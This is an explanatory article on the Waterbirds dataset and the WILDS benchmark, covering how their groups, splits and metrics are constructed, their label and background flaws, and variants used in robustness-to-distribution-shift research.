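# Waterbirds and the WILDS benchmark as tests of robustness to distribution shift

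## What Waterbirds and WILDS are, and how they are related

Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures for testing whether an image classifier has learned to recognize birds or only the scenery behind them. WILDS is a benchmark, meaning a collection of datasets with fixed splits and scoring rules, for testing how well machine learning models perform when the data they are used on differ from their training data. Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh of Stanford University led the work on both. Waterbirds is not one of the WILDS datasets, although researchers sometimes think it is, and the WILDS software supports it.

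The task in Waterbirds is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. Each picture shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a background from another. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, while in the test data each kind of bird appears equally often over both. A classifier trained on this data may well label a mallard in a bamboo forest as a landbird.

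In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) further trained ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on the 4,795 training pictures until it classified all of them correctly. Its average accuracy on test pictures was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. The average is high because it reflects the training proportions, in which birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare.

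### The terms, with birds

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. For example, a model might be trained on pictures in which 5% of the waterbirds are over land, then tested on pictures in which half of them are.

The background in Waterbirds is a *spurious attribute*, a feature that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. For example, a pelican pictured in a forest is still a waterbird. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*, in which the bird does not match its usual background.

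*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM), the standard way to train a model, adjusts the model to minimize its average loss (a penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions) over the training examples, without regard to groups. This is risky on Waterbirds because only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of training accuracy. A model that ignored the bird and predicted "waterbird" whenever the picture showed water would be right on 95% of the training data, but on only half of the test data and none of the pictures in the minority groups.

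*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies worst. It is zero for the model that uses only backgrounds. Sagawa and Koh's team measured 60.0%, so their network had learned something about the birds as well as the backgrounds.

The remaining two terms are easiest to keep apart with a little notation. Sagawa and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of groups. Let P₁ to P₄ be the distributions of pictures within the four groups, and let q₁ to q₄ be the groups' shares, which add up to one. The training distribution is then

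P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + q₄P₄.

In a *subpopulation shift*, the same groups appear in training and test, and only their proportions differ. The Waterbirds dataset is an example. Waterbirds on land make up a tiny share of the training set and a much larger share of the test set, but they look the same in both.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of equation with *domains* in place of groups. A domain in WILDS is a labelled source or category of data, such as one hospital, one region or one demographic identity. *Domain generalization* is the task of doing well on domains that were absent from training, so their training share was zero. David, Kundaje and colleagues' slides for a conference talk on WILDS, *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, include an example. A model learns to identify animals in photographs from one set of wildlife cameras, and then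 has to identify a curassow, a large forest bird, on camera 246, which supplied no training pictures.

Researchers typically measure domain generalization by the average error over the new domains, and subpopulation shift by the error on the worst subpopulation. Of the ten WILDS datasets, five test domain generalization and four combine it with subpopulation shift. Only CivilComments, a collection of online comments, is a pure subpopulation shift like Waterbirds.

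### Where the two projects came from

Waterbirds was created to test a training method. Sagawa and Koh, working with Tatsunori Hashimoto of Microsoft and Percy Liang of Stanford, posted their paper in November 2019 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2020. The paper is mainly about group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst group. To test the method, they needed datasets with a known spurious attribute. They used two existing datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, and MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" correlate with the label "contradiction". They made Waterbirds themselves because earlier work had found that object recognition models can rely on the background instead of the object.

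The closing discussion of the 2019 paper lists real shifts that could be described with groups fixed in advance, including differences between patient populations in medicine and "batch effects" in biology, where measurements vary with the laboratory run that produced them. It leaves shifts that do not fit such groups to future work.

WILDS followed about a year later, with 23 authors. As on the Waterbirds paper, Koh and Sagawa are listed first as equal contributors, and Liang is last. This time the team used existing data, working with specialists in fields from wildlife monitoring to tumour detection who had collected it for their own purposes and had run into distribution shifts. One of the ten datasets, RxRx1, consists of cell images with the same batch effects that the 2019 paper had mentioned. The team presented the benchmark at the ICML conference in 2021.

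### Is Waterbirds part of WILDS?

Two papers from 2022 show this confusion. *Agree to Disagree* refers to Waterbirds in "the official version released in the WILDS suite". *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* calls the dataset "WILDS-Waterbirds" and lists it beside three datasets that do belong to the benchmark. That name is unfortunate because Koh and colleagues had added "-WILDS" to the names of their modified datasets to distinguish them from the originals.

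Koh and colleagues treat Waterbirds as separate from WILDS. Their WILDS paper mentions it in a survey of existing benchmarks, among datasets whose makers produced a shift by altering images, and says WILDS should complement these datasets. The conference slides list Waterbirds under "synthetic perturbations", on a page about datasets that do not focus on real-world shifts.

The release history also suggests that Waterbirds is not an official WILDS dataset. *WILDS v1.0 Release* (Sagawa, 2020) announced the first version of the package in December 2020, with seven official datasets. Version 1.1 added a code-completion dataset, Py150. *WILDS v1.2 Release + ICML Announcement* (Sagawa, 2021) announced two more, GlobalWheat and RxRx1, in July 2021. None of these ten datasets is Waterbirds, which is also missing from the dataset list on the WILDS project website and the table on the current WILDS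 package page.

Waterbirds is not one of the ten official WILDS datasets, but the WILDS code supports it. The release notes for version 1.2.1 include a correction to how the software scores Waterbirds. The software now computes the adjusted average accuracy, which weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, following the 2019 paper. Anyone who installs the package's source code can therefore train and score a model on Waterbirds with the same tools as on the official datasets.

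Like Waterbirds, several other datasets are included in the WILDS package but not in the benchmark. The release notes describe two "additional" datasets, SQF in version 1.1 and ENCODE in version 1.2.1, which the team prepared but kept out of the benchmark. In SQF, which uses records of police stops in New York, the team found large gaps in performance but concluded that the shift had not caused them. With ENCODE, a genomics dataset, they could not train a model that worked across all the cell types even without a shift. A later release added support for DomainNet, an older image dataset, so that the team could run its algorithms on existing data. The notes don't include a reason for adding Waterbirds, but the reason for adding DomainNet could also apply to it.

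Waterbirds seems to meet some, but not all, of the criteria that Koh and colleagues set for the official WILDS datasets. They wanted a shift that substantially lowers performance, and the fall from 97.3% to 60.0% seems to qualify. They also wanted a problem that a method has some chance of solving, with training data from several domains and labels to tell them apart, and Waterbirds has four labelled groups. Finally, they wanted splits and scores that reflect a real application, chosen together with experts in it. Waterbirds has no such application, because its images are cut-out birds placed on backgrounds such as bamboo forests.

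The mislabelling hardly affects the experiments themselves. *Agree to Disagree* took its training, validation and test splits from the WILDS library, which is a sensible source for them. But the name "WILDS-Waterbirds" can mislead readers, who may take a good score as evidence about naturally occurring shifts when the shift in Waterbirds is artificial.

Researchers still use both Waterbirds and WILDS, though the WILDS team no longer actively maintains its public leaderboard. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tests a way of fine-tuning image models on two of the official WILDS datasets, iWildCam (wildlife camera images) and FMoW (satellite images). *AIM* (2025), a paper on making image classifiers easier to interpret, uses Waterbirds and correctly describes it as synthetic.

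### Why the authors wanted both kinds of test

WILDS comes from the people who made Waterbirds, and it is not a repudiation of that dataset. In the published WILDS paper, Koh and colleagues call the existing benchmarks important testbeds because each isolates a well-defined shift and so allows a controlled experiment. In an early workshop version, Kundaje, Pierson and colleagues from the same team were more critical, complaining that previous work relied on artificial shifts "that can be unrealistic".

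In Waterbirds the experimenter knows what changed between training and test: how often each kind of bird appears over each kind of background. If a model does much worse on waterbirds over land than on waterbirds over water, the background is the obvious suspect, and there are few others. The experimenter can also change the strength of the effect. Sagawa and colleagues published scripts for choosing other backgrounds or other group sizes. One of the versions in *AIM* raises the link between bird and background from 95% to 100%, so that the training set contains no waterbird on land at all. (Strictly speaking this is no longer a subpopulation shift, since two of the four groups now have a training share of zero.)

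The drawback of this control is that the problem is artificial. The experimenter chose the 95% figure rather than estimating it from how often people photograph waterbirds on land.

In iWildCam, by contrast, cameras in different places differ in illumination, angle, background, vegetation, colour and how often each animal walks past, according to the WILDS website. All of these can change at once when ecologists put up a new camera. In an example from David and colleagues, a model's macro F1, a score that counts rare species as much as common ones, falls from 47.0% to 31.0% on unseen cameras. This drop helps ecologists know what to expect from the next camera, but it is much less useful for working out why the model fails, because the background is only one of half a dozen possible causes.

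CivilComments, where the task is to flag toxic comments, resembles Waterbirds more closely. Classifiers tend to associate toxicity with mentions of certain demographic identities, so they can misclassify a harmless comment that mentions one, much as they can misclassify the mallard in the forest. But the misleading link in CivilComments comes from what people wrote online, and no researcher chose its strength.

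Another reason Koh and colleagues wanted natural shifts is that a model robust to one shift may not be robust to another, so testing only on synthetic shifts could lead researchers to the wrong methods.

Calling Waterbirds artificial and WILDS natural needs some qualification. Waterbirds images are artificial combinations of real photographs, and the WILDS team substantially modified most of its ten datasets, partly to make the shift in each one clearer. The team also included only real shifts that cause a large drop in performance. It left out a dataset of driving scenes, for instance, because going from day to night caused no substantial drop if the training set was varied enough. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often shifts in deployment reduce performance.

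## How the Waterbirds images, groups and splits are made

Waterbirds combines birds from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with backgrounds from Places, a database of about 10 million pictures of scenes. Every CUB photograph comes with a species label and a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels, so Sagawa and colleagues could write a script that builds the whole dataset.

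### From photograph to composite

Sagawa and colleagues first label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, counting seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds. Their seabirds are gulls, terns, kittiwakes, jaegers, pelicans, cormorants, frigatebirds, albatrosses, fulmars, auklets and puffins, and their waterfowl are mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon. A guillemot is really a seabird and a grebe is not strictly waterfowl, but this doesn't affect the labels because both categories count as waterbirds. Kingfishers are in neither category, so they are labelled landbirds.

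The second step is to split the photographs. The team kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs, then set aside a random 20% of the training photographs for validation, which is used to choose between versions of a model before the final test.

The third step is choosing the background, which depends on the split. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background and 5% on the other (the 95/5 rule). In the validation and test sets, half of each kind appears on each background.

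Finally, the script cuts the bird out along its mask and pastes it onto a Places photograph. A water background is an ocean or a natural lake, and a land background is a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. The land backgrounds therefore include no fields, beaches or streets. The name of the released folder, waterbird_complete95_forest2water2, seems to refer to the 95% link between bird and background and the two categories each of forest and water.

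The majority-group images in Waterbirds are composites too. A gull over the ocean, for example, is cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a separate photograph of an ocean. If only the images with mismatched backgrounds were composites, a classifier could have used the seam around the bird to recognize the minority groups.

The other is that each CUB photograph appears only once. The dataset does not show the same pelican over both a lake and a forest, so comparing two groups also means comparing different birds. These differences should mostly average out, because each group has hundreds of test pictures and the backgrounds were assigned without regard to the individual photograph.

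### The four groups in numbers

Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, a paper on inferring groups without labels, list the number of pictures in every group and split:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
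| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The training total and the 56 waterbirds on land match the figures from Sagawa and colleagues. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) report the same four training counts in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. The three totals add up to 11,788, the number of images in CUB.

Each of the two minority groups makes up 5% of its class, but there are fewer waterbirds on land than landbirds on water because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

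### What shifts and what stays the same

Write *y* for the kind of bird and *a* for the background. The share of pictures in a group is then

P(*y*, *a*) = P(*y*) × P(*a* | *y*),

where the first factor is how common that kind of bird is and the second is how often it appears over that background. The shift in Waterbirds is in the second factor. The probability that a waterbird is over water falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test, and the same happens to landbirds over land.

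The share of waterbirds hardly changes between the splits, from 23.2% of the training images to 22.2% of the test images, and the small difference comes from how the photographs happened to be divided. Both splits take their birds from CUB and their backgrounds from the same four Places categories. A drop in accuracy on the minority groups is therefore not due to a new camera, a new kind of scene or a change in how common waterbirds are.

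A classifier has to predict the bird from a picture that includes the background, so the share of each bird on a given background also matters. Although 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, only 85% of the training pictures with a water background show a waterbird, because landbirds are so numerous that even 5% of them make up a noticeable share of the water pictures. Of the training pictures with a forest background, 98.4% show a landbird. Forest is therefore a much more reliable clue than water, and a classifier that relies on it will misclassify waterbirds on land. In the test set, the background doesn't help predict the bird, because 22.2% of the birds on either background are waterbirds.

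The balancing also raises the share of pictures with water backgrounds, from 26% in the training set to 50% in the test set. This happens because most birds are landbirds, and half of the landbirds in the test set appear over water.

### Why validation and test are balanced

Sagawa and colleagues give two reasons for balancing the backgrounds. The first is precision. Waterbirds is small, and a test set that kept the 95/5 rule would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land. If a model classified 85% of such pictures correctly, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points with 642 pictures. Many published differences between methods are only a few points, so the smaller group would have hidden them.

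This remedy was available only because the team made the pictures. They could not make more pictures of blond men for CelebA, the face dataset in the same paper. As a result, the smallest group in CelebA's test set has 180 pictures, according to Chakraborty and colleagues, although the whole test set is more than three times as large as the Waterbirds one.

The second reason is that Sagawa and colleagues wanted a stable set of hyperparameters for comparing several training methods. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a researcher chooses before training. The team chose them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which would be noisy if the worst group had only a dozen pictures.

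The balanced validation set makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. The team points out that someone with a real application would probably make a validation set by randomly splitting their data, which would leave it as skewed as the training set. Waterbirds instead provides 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains. Some methods benefit even more because they train on these images as well as using them for selection.

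Because the test set is balanced, its plain average accuracy also cannot be compared with accuracy on the training distribution, so the team reports the adjusted average.

### Variants, and a set of counts that does not match

Sagawa and colleagues warn that running their published script will not reproduce their exact dataset, because its random choices will differ. "Waterbirds" can therefore refer to slightly different sets of images in different papers.

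A paper from 2026 seems to be an example. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, study a way of rescaling a network's features before fitting a linear classifier to them. Their counts differ from the usual ones in the two large training groups and throughout the validation set:

| Group | Training, usual | Training, Holstege and colleagues | Validation, usual | Validation, Holstege and colleagues |
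|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,486 | 467 | 898 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 184 | 466 | 47 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 133 | 13 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,069 | 133 | 241 |

Holstege and colleagues do not explain the difference. Corrected species labels are an unlikely cause, because training and validation together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds in both versions. The new training set has 12 more waterbirds and 12 fewer landbirds, and the validation set has the reverse, which is what a new random draw of the 20% would produce. The minority counts stay at 184 and 56 because 5% of the slightly different class sizes rounds to the same numbers.

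The new version also cannot be a reshuffling of the released pictures, because the released training and validation sets together contain 3,965 landbirds on land, while the new ones contain 4,384. Someone must have pasted at least some of the birds onto new backgrounds. Most likely, the team, or whoever prepared their copy, ran the script again and applied the 95/5 rule to the validation set as well as the training set.

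The skewed validation set is a reasonable choice because it is closer to what a practitioner would have, but it changes how hard the task is for any method that uses validation data. Last-layer retraining, for example, fits a new final classifier on equal numbers of pictures from each group. The usual validation set has enough pictures for 133 per group, while the skewed one has enough for only 13. With 13 pictures, one mistake changes the group's measured accuracy by almost 8 points. Any ranking that includes scores from both versions should note the difference.

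Roder and Schweighofer make a variant with a 100% link between bird and background by removing the two minority groups from the training set. This takes out only 240 pictures and leaves 4,555. Every remaining training picture fits both the rule "label the bird" and the rule "label the scenery", so the labels don't favour the first. In their experiments, this change lowers the worst-group accuracy of standard training from 74.9% to 33.4%. Methods that give more weight to minority pictures have no such pictures to use. Roder and Schweighofer report plain test accuracy instead of the usual adjusted average, which would give the two missing groups a weight of zero.

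Chakraborty and colleagues change only the test pictures. They remove the backgrounds and leave just the birds, to check how far a trained model has avoided relying on scenery. This is a different kind of shift from the original one, since no training picture has an empty background. A model could do badly on it simply because the pictures look strange.

*Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) splits the bird task into one that separates 36 classes of seabird from 36 classes of landbird and another that separates 9 classes of waterfowl from 9 different classes of landbird. Each task has a balanced test set and two training sets, which differ in how strongly the background is linked to the type of bird. The background is misleading in both tasks, so researchers can study whether what a model learns about it in one task helps with the other.

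### Mislabelled birds

The species labels contain at least one mistake. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a table that marks CUB species as land or water, and it lists the Eastern Towhee, a songbird of thickets and woodland edges, as water. The towhee is not on the 2019 list of waterbirds, but terns are, and "Eastern" ends in "tern". A script that searched the species names for "tern" would match the towhee, along with the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, two other landbirds in CUB.

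The group counts suggest that all three are mislabelled in Waterbirds itself. CUB's official training portion has 5,994 photographs of 200 species, or about 30 for each, so the 1,379 waterbirds in the training and validation sets would come from about 46 species. The list of waterbirds, read as intended, covers 43 species in CUB, and the three landbirds with "tern" in their names make up the difference. This is an inference from arithmetic, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

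If it is right, roughly 7% of the test pictures labelled as waterbirds show landbirds. The effect on scores should depend on the kind of model. The training set includes dozens of towhees, meadowlarks and pewees with the wrong label, so a network trained on Waterbirds can learn to repeat the mistake. A vision-language model that classifies from a written description, without training on the dataset, would lose points for correctly classifying a towhee as a landbird. The errors could therefore make such models look several points worse on waterbirds than they are.

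### Ambiguous backgrounds and untidy pictures

The background labels are also imperfect, because they come from the category of the Places photograph, and a photograph of a lake may also include the wooded shore. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, show Waterbirds images whose backgrounds have features of both land and water. A method that uses group labels has to treat each of these backgrounds as entirely land or entirely water.

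They respond by replacing the fixed label with probabilities. They train a second classifier to recognize the background, using a small number of pictures whose groups are known, and apply it to the training set. A landbird in front of a wooded lake might then count as 60% "landbird on water" and 40% "landbird on land" (illustrative figures). The scheme treats the kind of bird as known, so it divides the probability between only two of the four groups.

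Using the probabilities made little difference on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.0% with them and 90.7% for ordinary Group DRO with fixed labels, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The first method also used far fewer group labels, which could have lowered its accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity. Still, it gives no sign that ambiguous backgrounds reduce the accuracy of the standard methods much.

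Some pictures also show people or other birds prominently beside the labelled bird, as Chakraborty and colleagues found when they looked at the mistakes of one of their trained classifiers. The people presumably come from the Places photographs, since the mask should remove everything from the CUB photograph except the bird. A mistake on a picture like this does not necessarily mean that the classifier relied on water or trees, although it counts against worst-group accuracy in the same way.

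A mask that is slightly too large could also leave a thin rim of the original scene around the bird, so a gull pasted into a bamboo forest might still have a little sea around its edges. Unlike the new background, this rim would still be related to the label in the test set, and a classifier could in principle use it. Seams and odd lighting are less of a concern because all four groups are cut and pasted in the same way, although they do make the images look less like real photographs.

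## How WILDS defines groups, splits and scores

Waterbirds has one kind of shift and four groups. WILDS has ten datasets, ranging from cell images to Python code, and defines distribution shift in terms of domains so that one definition fits them all.

### Data as a mixture of domains

Every WILDS example has an input *x*, a label *y* and a domain *d*. In iWildCam, *x* is a photograph, *y* is the species and *d* is the number of the camera. The equation for the four Waterbirds groups extends to any number of domains. With *n* domains, whose distributions are P₁ to Pₙ, the training distribution P and the test distribution P′ are

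P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₙPₙ

P′ = q′₁P₁ + q′₂P₂ + … + q′ₙPₙ

where qᵢ is domain *i*'s share of the training data and q′ᵢ is its share of the test data. Koh and colleagues define the two types of shift by which of these shares are zero. In domain generalization, no domain has a positive share in both mixtures, so the training and test domains are disjoint. In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, but the shares differ.

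The shares change between training and test, while P₁ to Pₙ stay the same, so the distribution within each domain must be the same in both splits. In Waterbirds, domains defined by background and label together meet this requirement. Waterbirds on land, for example, look alike in both splits. Domains defined by background alone would not meet it, because waterbirds are much rarer among the water pictures in the test set than among those in the training set. The distribution inside the "water" domain would therefore change, and the equations would no longer describe the shift.

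Some cases don't fit either definition neatly. A camera that supplied three of 100,000 training photographs counts as seen, although in practice it is almost new. WILDS therefore also allows hybrids of the two types.

During training, the learning algorithm receives the domain of every example. Whether the model also receives it at test time depends on the application. A satellite operator knows which continent an image shows, but a CivilComments model gets only the text of the comment.

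The type of shift in each WILDS dataset is based on how the problem arises in practice. Ecologists keep putting up new cameras and shops keep gaining new customers, so iWildCam and Amazon (a set of product reviews) use unseen cameras and unseen reviewers for testing. Collecting labelled data from another hospital is expensive, so Camelyon17 (tumour detection in tissue slides) uses an unseen hospital for testing. CivilComments has a subpopulation shift because all the demographic identities appear in the training data, but some are rare.

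### Which datasets qualified

Besides showing a substantial drop in performance, a dataset had to be relevant to a real application and have some prospect of a solution. Koh and colleagues judge relevance separately for the data, for the task and its metric, and for the split. For example, a split that trains a pedestrian detector on daytime photographs and tests it at night would be unrealistic, because anyone building a real detector would include some night photographs in training. In iWildCam, the task is a compromise. Ecologists often want to know how many animals of each species live in an area, but the task is only to name the species in each photograph.

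The WILDS paper uses the term "potential leverage" for the prospect of solving a distribution shift. This depends on the labelled training domains, from which a method might learn what varies between domains and what doesn't. Leverage differs greatly between datasets. Py150, the code-completion dataset, has over 5,300 code repositories for training and iWildCam has 243 cameras, but Camelyon17 has only three hospitals.

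### Measuring the drop

Measuring how much a shift lowers a model's performance requires knowing how well the model does without the shift (its in-distribution performance). Researchers usually estimate this by testing the model on data held out from the training set. Koh and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because the held-out data may simply be easier. They recommend measuring in-distribution performance on the test distribution P′ wherever possible.

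In GlobalWheat, one of the WILDS datasets, a model has to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America and Australia. A standard model scores 77.1% on held-back European photographs and 51.2% on the test set, a drop of about 26 points. But densely planted wheat is harder for any model, and planting density varies by region, so part of the drop may come from the test photographs being harder.

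To separate the two effects, the team moved half of the test photographs into the training set, removed the same number of European ones, and tested on the other half. The new model scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the original model on the same photographs. The drop due to the shift is therefore closer to 14 points than 26. It could be somewhat larger than 14, because the new model also trained on European wheat and might have scored higher if trained only on data from the test regions.

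This comparison is called *mixed-to-test*. Training only on P′ would be cleaner, but none of the ten datasets has enough labelled data from its test domains. Where even the mixed version was impractical or unnecessary, the team used one of three substitutes:

- *Train-to-train* is the usual test on held-back training data. It is reasonable for iWildCam, where the team divided hundreds of cameras at random, so neither set should be harder.
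- *Average* compares the model's average score with its score on the worst subpopulations.
- *Random split* shuffles all the data before dividing it, so that training and test have the same distribution.

In WILDS terminology, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is an "average" comparison. Some of this gap could arise because waterbirds on land are harder for any model to recognize. This would be fairly easy to check, because the published script can generate a training set with balanced backgrounds.

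The team also used this kind of comparison to rule out the New York police-stop records. Training models specifically on the racial groups and locations with the worst results did not shrink the gaps, which suggested that the data for those groups and places were simply noisier.

### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Domain | Type of shift | Metric | In-distribution comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
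| iWildCam | Camera | Domain generalization | Macro F1 | Train-to-train |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Domain generalization | Average accuracy | Train-to-train |
| RxRx1 | Experimental batch | Domain generalization | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular scaffold (a cluster of similar molecules) | Domain generalization | Average precision over 128 lab tests | Random split |
| GlobalWheat | Photo session (place, time and sensor) | Domain generalization | Accuracy averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test |
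| CivilComments | Demographic identity mentioned | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy | Average |
| FMoW | Year and region | Hybrid | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test |
| PovertyMap | Country, and urban or rural | Hybrid | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | Mixed-to-test |
| Amazon | Reviewer | Hybrid | 10th percentile of accuracy per reviewer | Average |
| Py150 | Code repository | Hybrid | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train |

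The metrics vary by dataset to suit each application. Average accuracy would be a poor measure for iWildCam, where about a third of the photographs are empty and the rare species are often the ones conservationists most need to track. GlobalWheat's score is the average over photo sessions rather than the worst session's result, because some sessions are hard regardless of the shift. Even a model trained partly on photographs from one Arizona session reached only 34.7% on that session.

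In PovertyMap, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth in unseen countries is 0.78 overall, but when urban and rural areas are scored separately, the lower of the two correlations is only 0.45. The overall score can overstate how well a model performs because much of it comes from telling cities from countryside, which is much easier than telling a poor village from a less poor one.

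Most of the datasets have one validation set from domains in the training data and another from domains outside it. In iWildCam, 243 cameras supply the training photographs, 32 others supply a validation set and 48 others supply the test set. Two smaller sets contain photographs that the training cameras took on other days. The WILDS team chooses its models using the validation set from the 32 new cameras, so that the shift in validation resembles the shift in the test without being identical.

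### CivilComments and its overlapping groups

CivilComments consists of 448,000 comments on online articles, and at least ten crowdworkers judged whether each one was toxic. Crowdworkers also recorded whether the comment mentioned any of eight identities, regardless of who wrote it: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

For each identity *k*, Koh and colleagues compute two rates. The true positive rate, TPRₖ, is the share of toxic comments mentioning *k* that the model labels toxic. The true negative rate, TNRₖ, is the share of non-toxic comments mentioning *k* that it labels non-toxic. The score is the lowest of the sixteen numbers:

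score = min(TPR₁, TNR₁, TPR₂, TNR₂, …, TPR₈, TNR₈).

Each rate is the accuracy on one combination of identity and label, so this is worst-group accuracy with sixteen groups. Using only eight groups, one per identity, could hide differences in the kinds of mistakes a model makes. A model could be equally accurate on comments mentioning Muslims and comments mentioning Christians, even if its mistakes were mostly harmless comments flagged as toxic in the first group and mostly toxic comments missed in the second.

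Each picture in Waterbirds belongs to exactly one of the four groups, but a comment in CivilComments can belong to several of the sixteen groups or to none. For example, one comment asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, and crowdworkers judged it non-toxic. If a model flags it as toxic, the true negative rate falls for both identities. The test set has 133,782 comments, but the sixteen groups have 71,854 members in total, counting repeats, so at least 46% of the comments belong to no group and have no effect on the score.

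The adjusted average accuracy used for Waterbirds has no direct equivalent here, because the shares of overlapping groups don't add up to one.

Overlapping groups also complicate training, because group DRO, as originally designed, needs each example to be in a single group. The team's main version therefore used four groups, formed from the label and whether the comment mentions Black identity. They picked that identity because non-toxic comments mentioning it had the lowest accuracy among the non-toxic groups in an earlier run. A method can then do better on those four groups but worse on one of the sixteen used for scoring. In the team's experiments, accuracy did fall for some other groups, such as non-toxic comments mentioning LGBTQ identities. The team also tried treating all 512 combinations of label and identities as separate groups, with similar results. Waterbirds avoids this mismatch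 because it uses the same four groups for training and scoring.

In Waterbirds, the shift comes from changing the proportions of the groups in the test set. CivilComments divides its articles at random, so the groups appear in similar proportions in the training, validation and test sets. Its shift comes from scoring each group separately, as if each of the sixteen groups were its own test set.

Some groups would have been too small to score reliably, so the team tripled the original test set and merged several identities. "Other religions", for example, combines mentions of Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other identities. Its toxic comments are still the smallest group, with 520 in the test set, comparable to the 642 test pictures of waterbirds on land.

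A low score on one group doesn't prove that the model is biased by the identity. Crowdworkers may disagree more about comments on some subjects, which would make those labels noisier. The team could not test for this by training on one group at a time, because there were too few comments. (Those mentioning Black identity make up less than 4% of the training data.)

### FMoW, a shift in both time and region

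FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training set has 76,863 images from before 2013, the validation set has 19,915 from 2013 up to 2016, and the test set has 22,108 from 2016 onwards. The years don't overlap, so the split in time is domain generalization. All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in every split in unequal numbers and, as in a subpopulation shift, the score is the accuracy on the worst region.

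FMoW is a hybrid only if year and region are treated separately. If each pair of year and region were one domain, every test domain, such as "Africa in 2017", would be absent from the training set, and FMoW would be pure domain generalization. Treating year and region separately is more useful because the two kinds of shift interact.

Koh and colleagues found that a standard model was 69.1% accurate on African images from the training years, better than on images from Asia, Europe or the Americas. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 60% in every other region. Testing the regions only on images from the training years would not have revealed this large gap.

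Oceania also has few training images, but its accuracy held up much better, so a shortage of images can't be the whole explanation. Africa has a different mix of buildings, with more single-family homes and fewer recreational facilities, which the team suggests is a partial cause. But the team found no comparably large change in the mix of categories over time, so the difference in buildings alone doesn't explain why the gap appeared later. The team also suggests that Africa changed more over the period. Adding images from the later years to the training data raised accuracy on the worst region to 48.6%, which suggests that much of the problem is the shift and not the difficulty of the later images.

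FMoW, like CivilComments, uses different groups for training and scoring. In the WILDS experiments, Group DRO used years as the groups on FMoW, so it minimized the loss on the worst year, but the benchmark score is for the worst region.

### One picture through the code

The WILDS Python package handles all of these datasets in the same way. For a Waterbirds training picture of a mallard in a bamboo forest, for example, the dataset object returns the picture, its label ("waterbird") and a row of metadata that includes the background ("land"). The rows for all the pictures make up the metadata array.

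Next, a component called a Grouper converts the metadata into a group number, using the fields the user chooses. With background and label, it divides Waterbirds into the usual four groups and puts the mallard in the group of waterbirds on land. With the label alone, it creates two groups, one for each kind of bird. The user can change the groups without changing the data.

A data loader then selects the examples for each training step. According to the WILDS documentation, the standard loader shuffles the training set, as ERM requires. The group loader first picks some groups and then takes a fixed number of examples from each. By default, it is equally likely to pick any group, whatever the group's size.

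This makes a large difference to the mallard. Its group is only 1.2% of the training set, but with uniform sampling it supplies a quarter of the pictures the network sees. Over as many draws as there are training pictures, the mallard would appear about 21 times on average, and a typical landbird on land would appear only about once in every three such rounds. For Group DRO, Koh and colleagues draw each picture independently but keep the equal chances for the groups. (A user can also turn the uniform sampling off.)

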